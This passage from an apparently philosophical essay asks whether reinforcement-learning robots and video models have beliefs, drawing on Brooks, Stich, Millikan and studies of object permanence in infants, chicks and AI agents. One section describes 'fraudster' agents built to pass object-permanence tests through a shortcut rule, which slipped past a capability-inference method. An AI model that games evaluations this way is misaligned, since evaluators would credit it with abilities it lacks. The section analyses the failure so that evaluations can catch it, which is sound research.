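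In a sense, the robot now has reason to drive round A, but its estimate does not represent what it will find there. An agent that learns a model stores this information separately. Butlin describes one such method, R-Max, which keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each state, then looks several steps ahead. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Butlin argues that agents that search ahead with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons, while other reinforcement learners can still have a minimal form of agency.

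Other papers use different criteria. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires an agent to be able to model the outcomes of its actions, which would exclude the Q-learner. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares agents without models to people acting quickly and out of habit, and argues that such agents can have intentions too.

An engineer could see the difference by making packages behind B worthless. If she changed the relevant entry in the R-Max robot's reward table, the robot would stop going to B on its next trip. The Q-learner would keep going until enough unrewarded trips had lowered its estimates. Both robots might have a state that stood for the package's location, so the Q-learner might still have beliefs about where packages are. But only the R-Max robot has a separate record of what its actions will do, which it could use to pursue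 a new goal. The engineer could also read what that robot expects without reading what it values, although the two may be much harder to separate in a neural network without tables.

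## The view that robots can sense and act without beliefs

A robot trained by Q-learning can fetch packages reliably without storing what its actions lead to. Perhaps it can also do this without believing anything, in which case an observer who credits it with beliefs has mistaken skill for belief. Some who hold this view deny that skilled behaviour needs inner representations. Others accept that the robot has representations but deny that they are beliefs, because a belief can serve many purposes and these representations serve only one or two.

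### Brooks's layered robots

Many mobile robots of the early 1980s built a model of the room from their sensor readings, used it to plan a route, and only then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that engineers should drop the central model, because a robot could look at the world again whenever it needed to know something.

Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer of one robot stopped it if its sonar detected anything dead ahead, and otherwise pushed it away from nearby objects with a force that fell with the square of the distance. A second layer chose a random heading every ten seconds or so and combined it with the push. A third picked out distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random heading. The lower layers kept working when engineers added a new one. No part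 of the robot kept a description of a chair it swerved round, though someone watching might say it believed the chair was in its way.

Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks explained that the part of Herbert that found cans sent the arm no message about them. It drove the robot up to a can and lined it up. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke a beam of light between them. Herbert as a whole behaved as if it knew there was a can in front of it.

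The warehouse robot would be using Brooks's method if it stayed pointing at screen A, but it spends a minute on other work. If the screens look the same when it returns, and it has left no trace such as a mark on the floor, something inside it must depend on where the package went.

Brooks could accept this. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same main title as his paper, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". A record of which screen hides the package could be one such model. His robots show that some behaviour needs much less inner machinery than observers expect, and he left open how much other behaviour needs. Later work offers a proof that sufficiently capable agents must encode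 a world model.

### Grasping without representing

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Enactivists think of a mind as an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Hutto and Myin accept that an animal's activity is directed at the fruit it grasps or the prey it chases, and that the history of its species helps explain why. They deny that the animal must therefore represent the world as being some way, which would require a state that could be true or false.

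Hutto and Myin argue that information in nature is only correlation. A tree's rings vary with its age, for example, but they are not a statement about its age that could be false. If evolution has favoured an organism's use of such a correlation, that explains what the organism responds to, but Hutto and Myin do not think it also gives the organism a state with truth conditions. They think truth conditions come only with shared practices, above all language, in which people hold one another to standards of correctness. Their view is close to Davidson's, though they are more willing than he was to attribute minds to creatures without language.

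They had organisms in mind, but the argument also applies to a trained robot. When the robot lowers its gripper onto a shadow, they could say that a response has misfired, as when an eye blinks though nothing is about to hit it. On their view, the robot has failed to get a package but hasn't got anything wrong about the world.

Enactivists often present movement guided by perception as the clearest case of cognition without representation. Researchers also study such movement with reinforcement learning algorithms. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021) replies to the enactivists by arguing that this approach can be interpreted in representational terms.

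Suppose a robot picks packages from a conveyor belt that runs at 0.5 metres per second, and its camera image is 0.2 seconds old when the gripper responds to it. The package is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 metres ahead of where the image shows it. A controller could reach 10 centimetres ahead every time, but if the belt's speed doubled, it would miss by 10 centimetres. A controller that worked out the speed from successive images would reach 20 centimetres ahead and succeed. If the belt then stopped just after the camera took its last picture, this second controller would reach 20 centimetres too far. The natural explanation is that it relied on a wrong estimate of the package's position.

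Hutto and Myin can accept every number in this example. They would say that an inner quantity varied with the package's position and then stopped doing so, and that "estimate" and "wrong" are the engineer's words. The fact that we can interpret the quantity as a representation doesn't show that we must. But their objection would apply to any inner state of an agent without language, whatever the agent did with it, so no experiment on the robot could count against it. The objection also applies to dogs and young infants, so it gives no special reason to doubt that robots have beliefs. An engineer who wants to know why the gripper overshot will look for the same quantity whether or not she calls it an estimate.

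### States cut off from general inference

A critic can accept that the robot represents where the package is and still deny that it believes anything. The critic can appeal to Stich (1978), whose *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states. Subdoxastic states carry information and help to produce beliefs, but are not beliefs themselves.

One of Stich's examples comes from Bela Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, people saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but viewers can't report it and know only that some dots look nearer or farther away. Stich thought the state registering the shift was obviously not a belief. One reason was that people normally have conscious access to their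 beliefs and can report them. The other was that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

His example of a state without this second feature is a rule of grammar. Suppose a speaker's brain stores the rule and uses it to understand sentences. She also believes that if the rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she can't use the stored rule as a premise. If she came to believe the rule by reading about it, she probably would draw that conclusion.

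The robot cannot report anything in words, and nobody knows how to test it for consciousness, so an engineer has to look at whether its states combine in inference. Suppose the robot has learned that loading door 2 is open whenever a package goes behind A. Later, with a package behind A, it has to leave the building on an unrelated errand. If the state that tracks the package also sends the robot to door 2, that state has combined with something else the robot has learned, which the speaker's stored rule could not do. If the robot tries the doors at random, even though it would have driven straight to A for the package, the state looks subdoxastic.

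What can change the state also matters. Only visual input can change the state that registers the shifted dots, whereas a person could read an instrument or ask someone she trusts and come to believe that the dots were shifted. The engineer can check whether the robot's tracking state changes only when its camera detects a package moving, or also when a floor sensor detects a weight behind B or the robot finds nothing behind A.

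The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onwards. Since we infer only from what we believe, he reasoned, these stimulations are beliefs. Stich agreed that perception may well involve inference at that early stage, but concluded that inference can also connect states that are not beliefs. So even if a robot's state estimator is making inferences when it applies the rules of probability to camera readings, those readings need not be beliefs.

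Stich's distinction is harder to apply to a robot than to a person, because he described subdoxastic states as isolated from a large, integrated body of beliefs. The warehouse robot may have no such body of beliefs. Its tracking state might combine freely with everything else the robot has learned, and so not be isolated, but only because the robot has learned so little.

It's also unclear whether integration makes a state a belief. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion that shares its title with Stich's, describes a hypothetical person who has conscious access to a rule of grammar and is disposed to judge it correct, but not to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. If we say that she believes the rule and is merely unreasonable, conscious access matters more than integration. Someone who holds that view could deny that the robot has beliefs, however well it did in the engineer's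 tests.

### Thoughts with interchangeable parts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a requirement on thought that he called the generality constraint. A thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. Fodor offered his similar observation about Mengzi and Gaozi as evidence for inner sentences, but Evans thought of concepts as abilities and did not require inner sentences.

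An engineer has to test the robot on a combination it has never encountered. Suppose the robot has tracked packages behind both screens but has always found its battery charger in the open. While the robot watches, someone slides the charger behind screen A. If, without further training, the robot drives behind A when its battery runs low, it has combined what it can represent about the charger with what it can represent about the screen. If it searches only where the charger used to stand, it may represent "package behind A" as a single unit, with no part that stands for being behind A.

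How much a failure would matter depends on how demanding the constraint is. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, point out that Evans himself limited it by excluding combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that Caesar is a prime number, and by conceding that our actual thinking may only approximate the ideal. They also identify several questions he left open, including what it takes to entertain a thought and how many of the possible combinations a thinker must manage. Strict answers to all of these questions would mean that even people fail the constraint, while lax answers to all of them would let almost anything pass.

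*The Generality of Particular Thought* argues for a weaker version of the generality constraint, and Carruthers (2009) argues that the well-motivated versions support the view that invertebrates have genuine concepts. If a bee meets those versions, a robot that can look for its charger behind a screen has a fair chance of meeting them too.

The robot would find it harder to meet Elisabeth Camp's demand that a thinker be able to have a thought independently of any particular stimulus. A robot with an explicit world model could run the model with the charger behind A even when the charger is in plain view elsewhere. A robot that only tracks where things are has no obvious way to consider an arrangement it doesn't take to be actual. Quilty-Dunn rejects the demand. He argues that perception already represents objects in propositional form, and that this ability develops before creatures can use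 such representations in inference. If he is right, a tracking state could have the structure of a thought even in a robot that could do very little with it.

### Describing and directing at once

Ruth Millikan, who drew on the past successes of inner states to explain what they represent, also asked what kinds of representation a simple creature needs. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) starts with a grocery list, which can be an inventory that should match what is in the bag or a shopping list that guides what someone puts there. She compares beliefs to inventories and desires to shopping lists, but thinks that more primitive representations do both jobs at once.

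Millikan's example is a hen's food call, which means both "there is food here" and "come and eat." The call leads directly to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming a belief about the food and working out what to do from its desire to eat. An agent that stores facts it has no immediate use for must be able to combine them with goals later, so Millikan concluded that purely descriptive representations require at least a simple capacity for practical inference.

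Having an inner map isn't enough to meet this standard. Millikan cites evidence that honeybees have a map of their surroundings and mark the position of nectar on it in response to another bee's dance. If a bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar and collect it, the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee there. She adds in a note that a bee ignores a dance that places nectar where the bee has previously found a large body of water. The map therefore seems to help the bee decide which dances to follow, even if each mark has only one use.

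The warehouse robot's tracking state could likewise combine a description with an instruction, as in "package behind A, go and get it". To test this, the engineer could give the robot a floor-polishing job in which it must keep away from packages. If the state only describes where the package is, the state that used to send the robot to A should now make it avoid A. She could check this by altering the state to register B during a polishing run. If the robot avoids B instead, it is using the altered state for the new task.

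Avoiding the package after training would not show that the robot's state represents the package's location, because training might only have reversed a command. Suppose the state amounts to "turn left", which leads to A from the robot's usual starting point. Training could reverse this to "turn right", and the robot would avoid A. But if it started from the far side of the screens, where A is on its right, it would turn towards the package. A state that represents the package's location would still keep the robot away.

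Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe the world and direct action, then theories like Millikan's entail that all representations do. Millikan's distinction would then fail to separate the robot's tracking state from a human belief. The engineer could still learn something by counting how many different actions the state can guide.

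### Belief by degrees

The best reply to those who grant that robots have representations but deny that they have beliefs is that each of their requirements for belief comes in degrees. A tracking state can combine with one other piece of information or with hundreds, and can guide two tasks or twenty. Stich himself thought that a state represents something by resembling the corresponding belief, and that no minimum degree of resemblance is required, so it would be odd to insist on a sharp boundary for belief alone. Human beliefs don't meet the requirements perfectly either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words are less sophisticated than we suppose and that their non-verbal states are more sophisticated, which makes both equally good candidates for belief.

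Stich's view still makes a prediction that the degrees view does not. He thought that beliefs form one integrated system, while subdoxastic states belong to separate systems, each with a special job. If robots have only the special-purpose systems, they should not be able to use what they learn from one task in another.

An engineer could check this with four sources of information about the package and four uses for that information. The sources might be the camera, a floor sensor, a thump from behind a screen, and finding the other screen empty. The uses might be to fetch the package, avoid it, light the lamp for its screen, or park where the robot blocks access to it. She trains the robot on eight of the 16 pairings, chosen so that each source and each use occurs twice, and tests it on the other eight. For example, the robot may have learned to fetch a package after a thump and to avoid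 one it has seen, but never to avoid one after a thump.

With two screens, a robot whose tracking states were separate would choose correctly in about half of the trials on the untrained pairings. A robot with one shared state should do almost as well on them as on the trained ones. The degrees view allows any result in between, so a robot that got five of the eight untrained pairings right would support it against Stich's sharper division. Repeating the test for other things the robot tracks, such as its charger and blocked aisles, would show whether its states fall into two distinct groups or spread along a scale.

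If the robot failed, the result would be harder to interpret than if it succeeded, because eight pairings may be too few for a network to learn that the sources all concern the same package. The engineer should therefore repeat the experiment with more sources and uses. If the robot trained on hundreds of pairings and still failed on new ones, those who deny that it has beliefs would have a strong case. If it succeeded, they could still demand more tasks or kinds of inference, but they would need to say how many before the next experiment.

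## Object permanence in infants, animals and artificial agents

A creature has object permanence if it treats objects as continuing to exist when it cannot perceive them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began testing for this in the 1920s by hiding toys from his infant children to see whether they would look for them. Psychologists have since tried versions of his tests on other infants, apes and birds, and engineers have adapted them for artificial agents.

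An infant can't see a hidden toy. If where she reaches still depends on where the toy is, something inside her must carry that information, as in the warehouse robot, and it can't be in words because she has none. But an infant or a robot may also reach the right place without registering that anything is there, so researchers have argued for decades about which successes count as evidence of object permanence.

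### Piaget's search tasks

Piaget thought that intelligent action comes before language. In a passage that New Learning Online's *Piaget’s Stages of Child Development* reproduces, he defines the permanent object as one that "continues to exist outside of the perceptual field", and suggests that it is the most important constant infants construct before they speak. He thought they construct it gradually. The ages below for the last two steps come from the encyclopedia article *Object Concept, Development of*.

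| Age | What the infant typically does |
|---|---|
| Birth to 4 months | Does not search for an object that disappears |
| 4 to 8 months | Reaches for a partly covered toy, but not for one that a cloth covers completely |
| 8 to 12 months | Lifts the cloth, but may search where it found the toy before |
| 12 to 18 months | Searches the latest hiding place, if it saw the toy go there |
| 18 to 24 months | Finds a toy that someone moved without its seeing the move |

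Infants aged 8 to 12 months make a mistake known as the A-not-B error. Piaget's daughter Jacqueline made it at ten months. He twice hid her toy parrot under the mattress on her left, at place A, and both times she found it. Then he moved the parrot slowly to her right and hid it at B. She watched closely, but then turned to her left and searched at A.

Piaget (1955), in *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, held that infants construct their world through sensorimotor intelligence, meaning looking, reaching, grasping and similar actions. On this view, the parrot was still part of a routine that had worked for Jacqueline, in which she searched on the left and a parrot turned up. She did not yet take it to be a thing with its own place. An infant has the full concept of an object only when she can find objects after movements she did not see, because her search then depends on where the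 object went rather than where she found it before.

Jacqueline's error is a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from actions. If she wanted the parrot and believed it was at B, she should have searched at B. If she believed it was at A, she had disregarded something she had just watched closely. This one episode also doesn't rule out that she wanted to repeat the game on the left.

### Looking longer at impossible events

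A young infant might register where a toy is and still fail to search for it, because she cannot yet plan to lift a cloth with one hand and grasp with the other. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes a test that required only looking. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box, after about 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the experimenters secretly moved the box out of the way, and the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been.

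The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. A preference for new movements would have made them look longer at the shorter swing, because they had already seen the full swing many times. The experimenters concluded that five-month-olds understood that the box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. Piaget had put the first successful searches for hidden objects at least three months later.

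*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the test with younger infants. The four-and-a-half-month-olds also looked longer at the impossible event, but among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, only those who had quickly lost interest in the first phase did. In control experiments without a box, infants showed no preference for the full swing.

Other experiments tested what infants register about a hidden object besides its existence. In one display from *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties of a hidden object* (1987), seven-month-olds watched a screen rise to the vertical and then slide backwards towards an object behind it. They seemed to expect the screen's stopping point to depend on where the object stood. In a 1991 study by Baillargeon and Julie DeVos, a toy carrot slid behind a screen with a window in its upper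 half and came out at the other side without appearing in the window. Infants of three and a half months looked longer when the carrot was tall enough that it should have appeared there.

The drawbridge result has a rival explanation that does not involve hidden objects. Infants often prefer a familiar sight until they have taken it in fully, and then prefer a new one. If the infants were still taking in the swinging screen when the test began, they would have looked longer at the full swing because it was familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested this by first getting each of 36 infants used to one of three events: a full swing with no block behind the screen, a shorter swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. All the infants then saw all three events, plus a shorter swing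 with no block. If infants find the passage through a block impossible, they should look at it longer whatever they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues found instead that novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

Baillargeon's control experiments count against this explanation, because the full swing was just as familiar to infants who never saw a box. A critic can reply that the box makes the scene more complicated, so infants take longer to process it and keep preferring the familiar event. But the critic then needs a different explanation for the carrot study, which has no swinging screen. Together, the looking studies make a fair case that infants under six months register something about hidden objects, though the drawbridge study alone is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

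### Faint memories and old habits

If five-month-olds register the hidden box, why don't they search for hidden toys until about eight months? Yuko Munakata and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997) that the record of a hidden object can be strong or weak, and that looking requires a weaker record than reaching does. They trained a neural network to predict what it would see next as a screen passed in front of an object. With training, the activity representing the hidden object grew stronger. It affected the network's predictions early in training, well before it was strong enough to control a simulated reach.

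One experiment tested whether infants fail to search for hidden objects only because the action is too hard. Seven-month-olds learned to pull a towel to bring a toy within reach. When a screen stood in front of the toy, they were more likely to pull the towel if the screen was transparent than if it was opaque. The action was the same in both cases, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

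On this account, infants make the A-not-B error when a tendency to search at A outweighs their memory of the toy at B. Each successful search at A strengthens the tendency, while the memory is more recent but fades. Longer delays should therefore produce more errors, and they do. Adele Diamond reported in 1985 that infants made the error at seven and a half months after a delay of less than two seconds, but at twelve months only after more than ten seconds.

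Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues thought the A-not-B error had little to do with objects, and showed that infants make it even when no toy is hidden. An experimenter waved one lid until the infant reached for it, repeated this several times, then waved a second lid, and the infant reached for the first. Infants who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial made the error less often, presumably because their posture no longer matched that of their earlier reaches. In *The Dynamics of Embodiment* (2001), Thelen and colleagues modelled the reach without a concept of an object, as the result of the latest cue and the memory of past reaches acting on one movement plan.

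This explains Jacqueline's mistake better than Piaget did, but it explains little about the results with the screen and the box, where infants had no earlier reaches to repeat. Munakata's account explains both kinds of result. It also implies that there may be no single day when an infant starts to believe that a hidden toy exists, which fits some philosophers' view that belief comes in degrees.

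A trained robot could make the same error. If 95% of packages in training went behind A, the robot might drive to A even when some internal state registered the package at B. An overseer who inferred from the trip that the robot had lost track of the package would be wrong.

### Chicks raised in an impossible world

Infants have seen thousands of things vanish and reappear before anyone can test them. Newborn chicks can walk and search within days of hatching, so experimenters can control everything they see before a test. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers whose walls displayed a virtual room. For the first four days, each chick saw a single moving object and nothing that could hide it. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and try to rejoin it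 when it goes away.

In the test, two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute, although they had never seen one thing hide another. Seven of the eight also passed a harder version, in which one screen moved to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Each chick had more than 700 trials, so these results do not depend on a few lucky choices. The preference weakened in the second minute, as one would expect if the chicks were relying on memory.

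In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a room where the object always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind, and four in a room where it always reappeared from behind the other screen. Both rules were equally regular. After seeing thousands of these events and no normal ones, the second group still waited by the screen the object had gone behind.

A rule of going to the place where the object was last seen would explain the chicks' choices in the second experiment, but not in the harder trials of the first, in which the object was last visible in the centre. A chick could pass those trials by staying with whatever covered the object, and the experiment does not show whether following that rule differs from registering that the object is there. To find out, an experimenter could show the chick that nothing is behind the screen as it leaves the centre, say by tilting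 it. A chick that merely followed the screen would still go with it.

Earlier work cited by Wood and colleagues found that chicks raised with objects that jumped about in plain view developed impaired object permanence. Jumps that happened out of sight had no effect. Before hatching, bursts of activity move across the chick's retina in connected patches, much as objects do. Wood and colleagues suggest that this activity prepares the brain to treat objects as lasting. A robot trained from scratch lacks this preparation, so it can only get object permanence from its training.

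### Animal-AI and O-PIAAGETS

The Animal-AI Environment is a video game in which an artificial agent takes the place of a laboratory animal. Its designers launched it with a competition and kept the details of the tests secret so that entrants could not train for them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) lists ten categories of test, including object permanence. A later paper with the same title (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an arena 40 times as wide as the agent, which experimenters can fill with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. The agent gains reward by touching certain objects, as an animal does by finding food, and loses a little as time passes.

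O-PIAAGETS, a set of more than 13,000 tests of object permanence, runs in this arena. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three of its tasks:

- In the cup task, a reward drops into one of three walled areas. The agent has to climb a ramp to get in and cannot get out again, so its first choice settles the matter.
- In the grid task, a reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
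- In the chick task, which comes from an experiment on real chicks, a reward rolls off from the centre towards one side. In some versions the lights go out while it is still between the two sides, and when they come back on it is out of sight behind a wall.

Each task also has control versions in which the reward stays visible, for example because the holes are shallow or the walls are transparent. If an agent passes these but fails the versions that hide the reward, poor steering does not explain the failure.

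Voudouris and colleagues tested 30 children aged four to seven and ten trained agents. Five agents used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly without building a model of the environment. The other five used Dreamer-v3, which learns an explicit world model. They also tested agents that moved at random and a "heuristic" agent with no memory, which followed fixed rules to approach any reward it could see, avoid danger and go round walls. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. PPO 3 and Dreamer 3 were trained on the visible versions of the tasks, and Dreamer 4 was trained on those and some of the hidden versions.

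| Agent | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Heuristic | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| PPO 3 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Children | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

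The children did about as well whether or not they could see the reward. No trained agent did nearly as well as the children when the reward was hidden. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence.

The clearest evidence that a trained agent lacks object permanence is Dreamer 3's record on the grid. It matched the children when the reward was visible but passed 5.7% of the versions in which the reward was hidden. If it had steered as well as it did in the visible versions and picked a hole at random, it would have passed about 11% of the hidden ones, assuming equal numbers with 4, 8 and 12 holes. This result shows that an agent can have an explicit world model and still lose track of things that go out of sight. Its failure on the cup task is much weaker evidence, because it also failed nearly every cup test in which it could see the reward. It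 failed most of the basic tests of moving around too, apparently because later training had overwritten what it learned first.

Success on the hidden versions of the chick task doesn't by itself show object permanence, because an agent that wanders round walls until a reward comes into view will often find one. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 did far better on these versions than random agents, but the heuristic agent, which remembers nothing, did about twice as well as either of them.

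The 2024 study tested small agents trained for at most 10 million steps. More training or a longer memory might change the scores. But the robot policies that failed to find a ball under a mug in 2026 suggest that newer systems still have the problem.

### Agents made to look as if they pass

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) asked whether the scores of an agent that passed nearly every test would show why it passed. They split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated a record of passes and failures for each on 2,188 tests. Team B received only the records and had to work out what each agent could do.

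Team B used a statistical model that relates the demands of each test, such as how far away the reward is, how long it stays hidden and whether there is a ramp, to abilities the agent might have. If an agent fails whenever there is lava, whether or not the reward is hidden, the model lowers its estimate of the agent's ability to handle lava but not its estimate of object permanence. This worked well for agents that Team A had given object permanence and one specific weakness. Team B described about 75% of all the agents correctly.

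Team A had also included two "fraudsters", agents that did not have object permanence but went to wherever they had last seen the reward. That rule works in the cup and hole tests but fails in some of the chick tests, where the reward changes direction in the dark and the rule leads the agent into lava. One fraudster passed every test on which the rule works and failed the rest. The other passed 95% of the tests on which the rule works and 25% of those on which it fails.

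The method did not catch either agent. Team B rated both as having object permanence and attributed the second agent's few failures to a slight preference for the left. The two agents passed 99% and 94% of all their tests, but only 36 of the 2,188 tests were hidden versions of the chick task.

The records nevertheless contained plenty of evidence. Suppose the rule fails on ten of the tests and an agent passes three of them. An agent with object permanence that passes 95% of tests would be much less likely to produce this result than the second fraudster, which passes 25% of such tests. The ratio of the two probabilities is

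$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.95}\right)^{3}\left(\frac{0.75}{0.05}\right)^{7}\approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

in the fraudster's favour. The other 2,178 tests favour neither, because both agents pass 95% of them. Ten tests would have been enough for someone who had thought of the fraudster's rule. Team B's model had no place for that rule, or for the type of task, so it treated the failures as noise or a bias. Burden and colleagues themselves say that the chick tests should count for most when an agent does well on everything else.

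Using several tasks helps because a trick that works on one may fail on another. An agent that always goes behind the biggest wall passes many chick tests, but it fails with three equal cups or a floor full of holes. But one could build an agent that goes to where it last saw the reward if the lights stayed on, and behind the biggest wall if they went out, and it would pass most tests of both kinds. An overseer can exclude the tricks she has thought of and keep inventing tests that the agent's designers didn't anticipate and its training didn't cover, but no fixed set of tests excludes every trick.

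The warehouse robot might drive to screen A only because it last saw the package at the screen's edge. To check, a tester could copy the chick experiment and have someone wheel screen A, with the package behind it, to the other end of the room while the robot's camera is on it. If the robot still drives to the screen's old position, it was following its last sighting of the package. The tester could also let the robot watch someone take the package out from behind A and load it onto a departing truck. A robot that remembers only where packages disappear might still search behind A.

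### Models that predict video

Researchers have also adapted the looking-time method for models that predict video. They measure the model's prediction error in place of looking time. A model passes if its error is higher for impossible events than for matching possible ones.

In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind described PLATO, a network inspired by research on infants. It represented each object separately and predicted how the objects would move and interact. Its prediction errors were larger for several kinds of impossible events than for possible ones, including events in which objects vanished behind a barrier. It learned this from only about 28 hours of simulated video. Similar networks that did not separate a scene into objects did worse. But PLATO's designers supplied outlines of the objects, so it did not have to find them itself. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation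 of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) criticize the general practice of giving a system information it should infer from visual input, arguing that the modellers are then doing the hard part. In *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) reported a system that learned object permanence from observation alone, by combining its current visual input with its own predictions about each object. Like PLATO, it had built-in slots for separate objects.

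V-JEPA, a model from Meta, has no such slots. It learned from ordinary videos by predicting missing parts, and it predicts an abstract summary of them instead of every pixel. Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested it in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025). Their measure of surprise at each moment was

$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

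where *ẑ*<sub>t</sub> is the model's prediction of the summary, *z*<sub>t</sub> is the summary of what the video then showed, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Given a possible and an impossible version of the same scene, the model should have the higher surprise for the impossible one. A model that guessed would manage this half the time. V-JEPA managed it 98% of the time on a benchmark called IntPhys, which includes vanishing objects, but only 66% and 62% of the time on two others. It did poorly where the answer depended on something shown much earlier. Models that predict pixels, and language models that accept video, were close to chance.

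A harder set of tests, IntPhys 2, followed within months. It uses more varied and realistic scenes to test whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. IntPhys 2 reported in June 2025 that most of the models tested scored at about chance, while people were almost always right. V-JEPA's 98% therefore did not show that the problem of hidden objects was solved, even for video. As with Dreamer 3 when the grid's holes became deep, a good score on one display was little evidence of how a model would do on another.

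### Is any of this surprise?

Davidson holds that surprise requires awareness of having been wrong. Garrido and colleagues' measure of surprise involves no such awareness. At test time, V-JEPA produces a prediction of the coming frames and a summary of the actual ones, and the researchers subtract one from the other. The model does not use the difference. It does not look longer or go back over the scene, and because its weights no longer change, it does not predict differently the next time.

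An infant who stares at the screen is at least responding to the mismatch. But a simple mechanism that keeps the eyes on whatever the brain predicted badly could also explain the staring. Looking time measures how much a display holds an infant's attention, not whether she takes herself to have been wrong.

Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall preferred to explore that toy and tended to bang it on the table. Those who had seen a toy apparently float in the air tended to drop it. The infants remembered what was odd about the event and chose an action that might help them investigate it. This is more than being startled, and it resembles the behaviour Weiss described in his superdog Arthur. But their actions were still about the toy and didn't require them to think about their own earlier beliefs, so Davidson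 could accept all these results and still deny that the infants were surprised.

Someone who doesn't already share his view has little reason to insist on such a thought. The infant expected one thing, saw another, and investigated. If belief requires only openness to correction, she has shown what it requires. The result would bear directly on robots if a robot found nothing behind A and then checked the screen for a gap before driving on to B.

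### What a pass would show

Object permanence matters to most views of belief, but their proponents would draw different conclusions from the same scores. For Davidson, even a perfect score would not show that a robot has beliefs, any more than the chicks' results show that they do, because none of the tests requires interpreting a speaker.

Interpretationists and dispositionalists have to explain why the fraudster lacks the belief, because it does almost everything a believer would do. They can say that "it goes to where it last saw the reward" predicts its behavior on every test, while "it believes the reward is still there" works on more than 2,000 tests but fails when the lights go out. The unusual tests therefore decide between the two descriptions, and if a robot had passed only the usual ones, it would remain unclear whether it had the belief. Believers can also make mistakes on this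 view. The children failed about a third of the hidden tests, but they failed about as many in which they could see the reward, so their mistakes give no reason to stop attributing the belief to them.

A representationalist may credit the fraudster with more, because to return to the last place it saw a reward, it must have stored that location and used the record to guide its behavior. But the record may represent only where a reward used to be visible, not that a reward is there now. Scores alone can distinguish these two contents only if the object moves or ceases to exist after the agent loses sight of it. Otherwise, a representationalist would want to examine the agent's internal states.

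The chicks raise a difficulty for those who think that beliefs must be open to evidence. They kept expecting things to stay where they went despite thousands of counterexamples, and in that respect the expectation resembles the isolated states that Stich distinguished from beliefs. But the chicks also registered which screen the object had gone behind, which changed from trial to trial. In Armstrong's terms, this record of the object's location is an entry on the chick's map, while the expectation is a fixed way of extending the map. One could call the entry a belief without calling the expectation one, and a robot's overseer mostly needs to know the entry.

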